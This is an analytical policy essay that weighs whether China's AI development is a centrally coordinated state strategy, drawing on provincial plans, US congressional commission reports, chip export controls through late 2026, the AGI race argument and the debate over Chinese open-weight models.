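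Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, made the most thorough case against the coordinated-strategy reading, arguing that the AIDP had upgraded local initiatives to the national level. In 2015 and 2016, before the plan appeared, 14 provinces announced a total of 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more afterwards, and Zeng thought many of these were old plans that officials had relabelled to win money from Beijing.

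The count is less conclusive than it looks. Zeng's own example is a plan for intelligent manufacturing that Guangdong, a southern province, published in February 2016. Beijing had made intelligent manufacturing a priority the year before in Made in China 2025, so Guangdong may have been following Beijing even though its plan came before the AIDP. Zeng would reply that some provincial plans date from as early as 2009. That would strengthen his case, but counting earlier plans requires a looser definition of "AI plan".

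His evidence from provincial targets is stronger. The State Council wanted a core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020. Shanghai aimed for 100 billion and Sichuan for 50 billion, enough together to meet the national target. Eleven provincial governments together aimed for 344 billion, while one widely cited estimate put the whole industry at 57 billion in 2019. These targets look like bids from governments competing for the same companies, engineers and investors, since a planner dividing up a national goal would not have produced them.

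Zeng found rivalry in Beijing too, where four central agencies fought over who should manage AI policy. He also cites a Deloitte report that at least 90% of China's AI companies were fake, having adopted the label to obtain subsidies. That figure is hard to take literally because it depends on how one defines AI, but it suggests that officials had trouble telling what they were paying for.

### Whether competition can serve a strategy

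Defenders of the coordinated-strategy reading can accept nearly all of this, because Beijing doesn't need to direct each mayor if the mayors' own ambitions serve its goals. Sheehan himself wrote that the local projects "all push in the same direction" by creating both demand for AI services and data for training systems. He also made an exception for chips and military work, where he found the government's approach far more top-down.

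Zeng accepted that Xi's remarks on AI "clearly demonstrated the mindset of great power competition", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that geopolitical factors are "largely irrelevant" to China's AI development. He responds that economic growth is the main goal, with geopolitical influence an extra, and that local officials care about the growth. This is plausible for a provincial subsidy programme but less convincing for military AI, which he hardly examines in his article.

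He also went too far in concluding that China was much less of a threat because its AI industry was decentralised. Zeng noted that many scholars credit local autonomy with China's economic miracle, and that private entrepreneurs created its leading internet companies. If so, decentralisation could make China a stronger competitor. Sayler's sentence, conversely, counts unity as an advantage without showing that unity produces better AI.

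Much of the dispute comes from using one word, "coordinated", for shared aims, for directed resources and for control over what companies do.

The evidence for shared aims is strong. Xi and the State Council repeatedly set out the same goals, ministries wrote plans to carry them out, and more than 15 provincial governments announced AI policies in response. Some of that was political performance, but officials put it on because Beijing's priorities matter to them.

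Beijing closely directed resources only in chips and military research. Elsewhere it raised overall spending on AI and let local governments choose the projects, which is why so many chose the same ones. Closer direction would have reduced this duplication and the money spent on sham companies.

The claim that the state controls companies has the least support. Private firms developed China's digital payments, one of the country's best-known technologies, without instructions from Beijing. Ding wrote in 2018 that the state was exploring party committees and special shareholdings as ways to influence the largest companies. But these powers, like the intelligence law Allen had described, are better suited to stopping companies from defying the state than to deciding what their engineers build.

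The more recent "AI Plus" initiative shows the same pattern. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024 (Robinson 2025), and the State Council issued a full policy in August 2025. It aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with AI devices and agents reaching more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The national aim is clear, and it depends on rapid adoption, which Ding had named in 2019 as a possible Chinese advantage. But the government cannot reach such a target the way it built the railways, because a great many businesses and households must decide that AI is worth using. DigiChina's translators had been similarly cautious about the AIDP's dates in *AI Policy and China*, crediting China with "remarkable efforts" since 2017 but suggesting that even the plan's drafters might call its targets educated guesses.

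### The commission's later hearings

Allen testified before the USCC in April 2023, at a hearing on export controls and investment screening. By then he had spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. His testimony, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, started from the premise of his 2019 report that China's leaders were firmly behind the AIDP. It also repeated the report's spending claim, with the same two regional pledges as evidence, despite CSET's later analysis.

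Allen's new evidence was about surveillance. In a few years the Chinese government had installed an enormous AI-enabled system to watch the people of Xinjiang, where it was persecuting Uyghurs and other Muslims, and had extended parts of it across the country. The speech-recognition company iFlytek supplied technology to identify people by their voices, and SenseTime supplied technology to identify them by their faces. Allen argued that this showed how effectively the security services could draw on China's AI companies. It is the best case for state direction that he or the 2019 witnesses offered, because it concerns systems in use. The state directed these companies as a rich customer that knew what it wanted, which is more reliable than directing them through a national plan.

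Toner and Kania had disagreed about Xinjiang in 2019. Toner thought people overstated the role of AI there, since the party also relied on many unsophisticated methods and would have liked the world to overestimate its technology. Kania considered surveillance technology central to the repression, and pointed out that people feared it even where it was incomplete. Both views fit Allen's evidence that the state could buy and install AI on a vast scale, but if Toner was right, the size of the system is a poor guide to the quality of the technology.

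Allen did not assume that this success would carry over to war, because an AI system needs training data that resemble the conditions it will operate in. Pictures of pedestrians, for example, do little to help a missile find its target. He also warned that articles in Chinese military journals were often individual opinion or speculation, and might exaggerate the PLA's strength. His main recommendation was better enforcement of export controls.

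The USCC returned to AI at a hearing on current and emerging technologies on 1 February 2024. Stokes (2024), of CNAS, covered military AI in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. A witness from CSET covered commercial AI, including investment trends, the institutions behind the industry's growth and the effect of new American limits on investment in Chinese technology. In its annual report later that year, the commission urged Congress to fund an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

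## The 2021 AI commission report, export controls and the race argument

In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. The act also asked it to examine competitiveness, research funding, the workforce and the risks of military use, according to NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, who included executives from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Eric Schmidt was chair and Robert Work vice chair. Both had warned about the AIDP in 2017, and they now had an official mandate to plan a response. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021, with about 750 pages that included draft laws and executive orders.

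### An organised rival

The commission described China as "organized, resourced, and determined" to win, a phrase quoted in both *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (Majlis, 2021) and NTD's *US Urged to Boost AI Weapons to Counter China's Rise*. The word "organized" expresses the reading of China's plan as a coordinated strategy. Schmidt and Work were more careful in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where they called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and said they took seriously its "ambition" to lead the world within a decade. This wording is closer to the AIDP's text than Schmidt's 2017 speech was.

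The commissioners wanted Washington to respond with a coordinated national strategy of its own. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Schmidt and Work called for "whole-of-nation action", borrowing the phrase American analysts had been using for China. They proposed a White House council on technology competitiveness, $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories.

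Most of the argument for whole-of-nation action depends less on China than the rhetoric suggests. Schmidt and Work justified such action by saying that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The government was short of technical staff, and a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's cutting-edge chips. The United States would need to fix those problems however Beijing ran its AI policy.

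The coordinated-strategy reading matters more to the case for industrial policy. Schmidt and Work dismissed criticism of such policy as "abstract". If competition among cities and companies produced much of China's progress, China's example is a poor argument for more central organisation in the United States.

The commissioners stressed central direction most when they discussed theft. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* says that the Communist Party was running a campaign of legal and illegal technology transfer, and that Chinese theft cost the United States $300 billion to $600 billion a year. The figure comes from a newspaper article quoting the government's counterintelligence chief, so it is little more than an official's estimate.

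Even so, the commission said that countering the campaign "does not require severing most ties" between the two countries' researchers, partly because 85% to 90% of top Chinese PhD students at American universities stayed in the United States after graduating. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission also thought the United States could compete without ending all technology trade with China.

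### What the commission proposed on chips

Like Schmidt in 2017, the commission thought it futile to control widely available algorithms, but it found that the machines used to make chips were scarcer. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, while an older type, the argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machine, can still make fairly advanced chips. Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

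In NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action*, the commissioners set the goal of staying two generations ahead of China in designing and making cutting-edge chips. They wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to presume denial of licences, so that an application would normally fail, for two kinds of equipment going to China:

- EUV lithography machines, along with specialised parts such as light sources and mirrors
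- ArF immersion machines capable of making chips at 16 nanometres and below

They expected this to make it hard for China to develop its own advanced factories, and to hamper its existing ones by making repairs harder.

The commission proposed much lighter controls on the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably damage the American chip industry and might leave it less competitive overall. Under its proposal, companies could keep selling high-end AI chips to China if they certified that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses and reported their sales to the Commerce Department every quarter.

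### The controls of October 2022 and after

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computing chips, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and items for supercomputers, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. The equipment restrictions resembled NSCAI's proposal, but those on AI chips went well beyond the certificates and sales reports the commission had suggested. The United States also acted unilaterally, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, whereas the commission had wanted to act together with Japan and the Netherlands.

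The October 2022 rule resembles the commission's recommendations, but that does not establish that the commission influenced it. The commission reported that Congress had adopted a number of its recommendations in the defence act for fiscal 2021, but that was well before the rule. The recommendations and the rule may both have extended an existing policy, since the first Trump administration had already kept ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, from selling them to China.

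The Bureau of Industry and Security has since tightened and loosened the controls several times. It updated them in October 2023 and again in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) of some advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

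In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker AI chips, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The seller must show that American customers will face no delay, ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to users in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test them. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in most other countries still face a presumption of denial, and the bureau confirmed in May that they need licences too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

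The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and tightened the controls outside China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence for chips that they know will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that rents substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit. The bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It formally rescinded most of the January 2025 framework, but Morrison Foerster's list of changes does not include a reversal of the H200 policy.

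| | NSCAI's proposal, 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Presume denial for EUV tools and for ArF immersion tools at 16 nanometres and below, jointly with Japan and the Netherlands | US-led restrictions on advanced tools, with no EUV machines for China |
| High-end AI chips | Allow sales with a certificate and quarterly reports | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips, presumption of denial for faster ones |
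| AI software | No controls on algorithms | No control on model weights, after the bureau rescinded the one from 2025 |

### What each argument for controls needs

Supporters of export controls have made several arguments, not all of which depend on the same facts about China. The argument for keeping American technology from the Chinese military requires only that the PLA can obtain civilian chips and models. There is little doubt that it can, since private companies were most of the suppliers in the military AI contracts that CSET examined. This argument holds whether or not Beijing also directs how a city such as Nanjing invests its venture fund.

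Export controls may not keep chips from China's military, because an army may need far fewer than a company training a leading model and could get enough through a modest amount of smuggling. NSCAI admitted that restrictions on particular uses would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. That is a reason to control sales to every Chinese buyer, but doing so would restrict many civilian companies because of a military risk.

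Export controls can slow Chinese AI as a whole only if chips are a bottleneck. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave good evidence of this to the House Select Committee on China at a hearing on 16 April 2026. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories must use older equipment to make their most advanced chips, printing patterns in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each. The committee has concluded that China cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale its ambitions require.

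Money is also a constraint, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Despite the shortage, Chinese laboratories have not fallen far behind. Chan thought they stayed close through more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The November rule targets the rented computing power.

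A chip shortage would slow a decentralised industry as surely as a coordinated one. It might slow the decentralised industry more, because its companies would have to compete for scarce chips that a state in full control could gather in one laboratory.

The race argument depends more than any other on reading China's plan as a coordinated strategy. Its supporters say that the first country to build a very powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, that China is trying to build it too, and that the United States must therefore move quickly. This assumes that China has the same goal as the United States and directs its effort well enough to get there first.

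### A Manhattan Project for AI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the race argument official advice in its 2024 annual report. The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) predicted that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor". The commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems at least as capable as people in every area of thought and better than the sharpest human minds at every task.

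The comparison is less encouraging than the commission intended. American scientists had pressed for the original project partly because they feared a German bomb, and later learned that Germany had not come close to building one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own researchers have since given a reason to think that China's programme, too, differs from the one Americans fear. *Two Loops*, their March 2026 working paper, explains that what China calls "general AI" is about development goals, such as making factories more productive, and about fitting models to particular industries, whereas AGI is about rivalling human thought.

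Chan told the House committee the same thing a month later. He said Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, "not to achieve AGI". He cited the AIDP and the AI Plus initiative, which both focus on applying AI. He added that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about building AGI.

That last point is the best reply that supporters of the race argument have. A laboratory that wants to build AGI doesn't need instructions from Beijing, and officials who care mainly about factories today could change their minds quickly if American companies succeeded. There could also be a secret programme that published plans would not reveal. But competition from a few Chinese companies, all with much less computing power than their American rivals, is a weak basis for an American state programme. The original proposal assumed that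 a rival state was also trying to build AGI.

Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, gave the same hearing a more hostile account of China that also fits the race argument poorly. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, called China a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030. He estimated that China was about seven months behind and said that "its ambitions outstrip its abilities", because it was short of capital, talent and chips and increasingly had to steal. If so, faster American progress would not leave China behind, since every advance would give it something new to copy. Better security would help more, and Mahmood wanted the government to advise AI companies on defending themselves.

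Mahmood's evidence of copying is substantial. The American developer Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, a Chinese developer. The evidence that the state was behind the copying is weaker. His clearest case involving the state is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets. Mahmood said the thefts followed an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers, but this espionage case offers little evidence of who decided to copy Anthropic's models.

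Mahmood also thought the steady seven-month gap pointed to copying, because independent work would be unlikely to produce such a constant gap. This is suggestive evidence at best, since two industries that read the same research and add computing power at similar rates could also stay a similar distance apart. Chan accepted that distillation was a serious problem but said it could improve a model only so far. Chan also said that American researchers recognised genuine innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories published.

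### Open-weight models as a state strategy

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, extended the coordinated-strategy reading to China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of their seven-month investigation into why American companies use these models. In the report itself, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee called the models' release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". Their 12 recommendations include barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American alternative, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

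The chairmen had evidence of official support. The State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing were helping leading developers bear heavy losses. Stanford HAI found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of open-weight models, though it was not the only cause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also described open weights as part of a national strategy, intended partly as a hedge against American chip controls.

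Yet the companies have good commercial reasons to publish their models. They are short of computing power and little known abroad, and free models attract users who run them on their own machines. Beijing could stop them, as Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out, but allowing a release is a much weaker form of direction than ordering one. The chairmen's evidence makes a good case for shared aims and some directed money, but a weaker case for state control of what the companies release.

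The dependence is also looser than it was with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Airbnb runs its customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing can't recall a model a company has already downloaded, though it could cut off later versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models could take six months, which would be disruptive but hardly crippling. The security risks are separate, since hidden flaws in a model would be dangerous whether or not Beijing had a plan for distributing it.

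The chairmen wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used "stolen intelligence to close the gap". Their description of China is much closer to Mahmood's fast follower than to a country running a rival Manhattan Project.

### Whether the controls unified China's effort

Critics of the export controls charge that they pushed China towards the unity that many supporters of the controls had assumed it already had. Chan, who still wants to keep the main controls, gave Congress a careful version of this charge. He said that two waves of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then in October 2022 and 2023, had led Chinese policymakers and companies into "an accelerated, whole-of-nation effort" to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain at home. Huawei now coordinates a network of chip factories and toolmakers, and China's latest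 Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

Gregory Allen replies that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. The dates support him, since Beijing adopted its national semiconductor plan in 2014 and Made in China 2025 in 2015, well before either wave of controls. Chan does not dispute this, and traces China's efforts back to chipmakers founded in the 1990s and in 2000. NSCAI had also proposed export controls partly to slow the domestic industries that rivals were already trying to build.

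The American controls probably did a great deal to make Chinese companies share an aim Beijing already had. For years after the 2014 plan, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips when they could buy Nvidia's, and Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of that market, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cited. Some of this shift was automatic, since the controls had kept Nvidia from selling its best products in China. But the shift also gave Huawei paying customers who had a reason to help make its chips work, which Beijing's plans alone had not done.

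A ban on chipmaking tools limits how many advanced chips China can produce, while a ban on finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones. NSCAI's original proposal was strict on tools and lenient on chips, so it would have done less to push Chinese companies towards Huawei. But it would also have let Chinese laboratories buy far more computing power in the meantime, which the October 2022 controls were meant to prevent.
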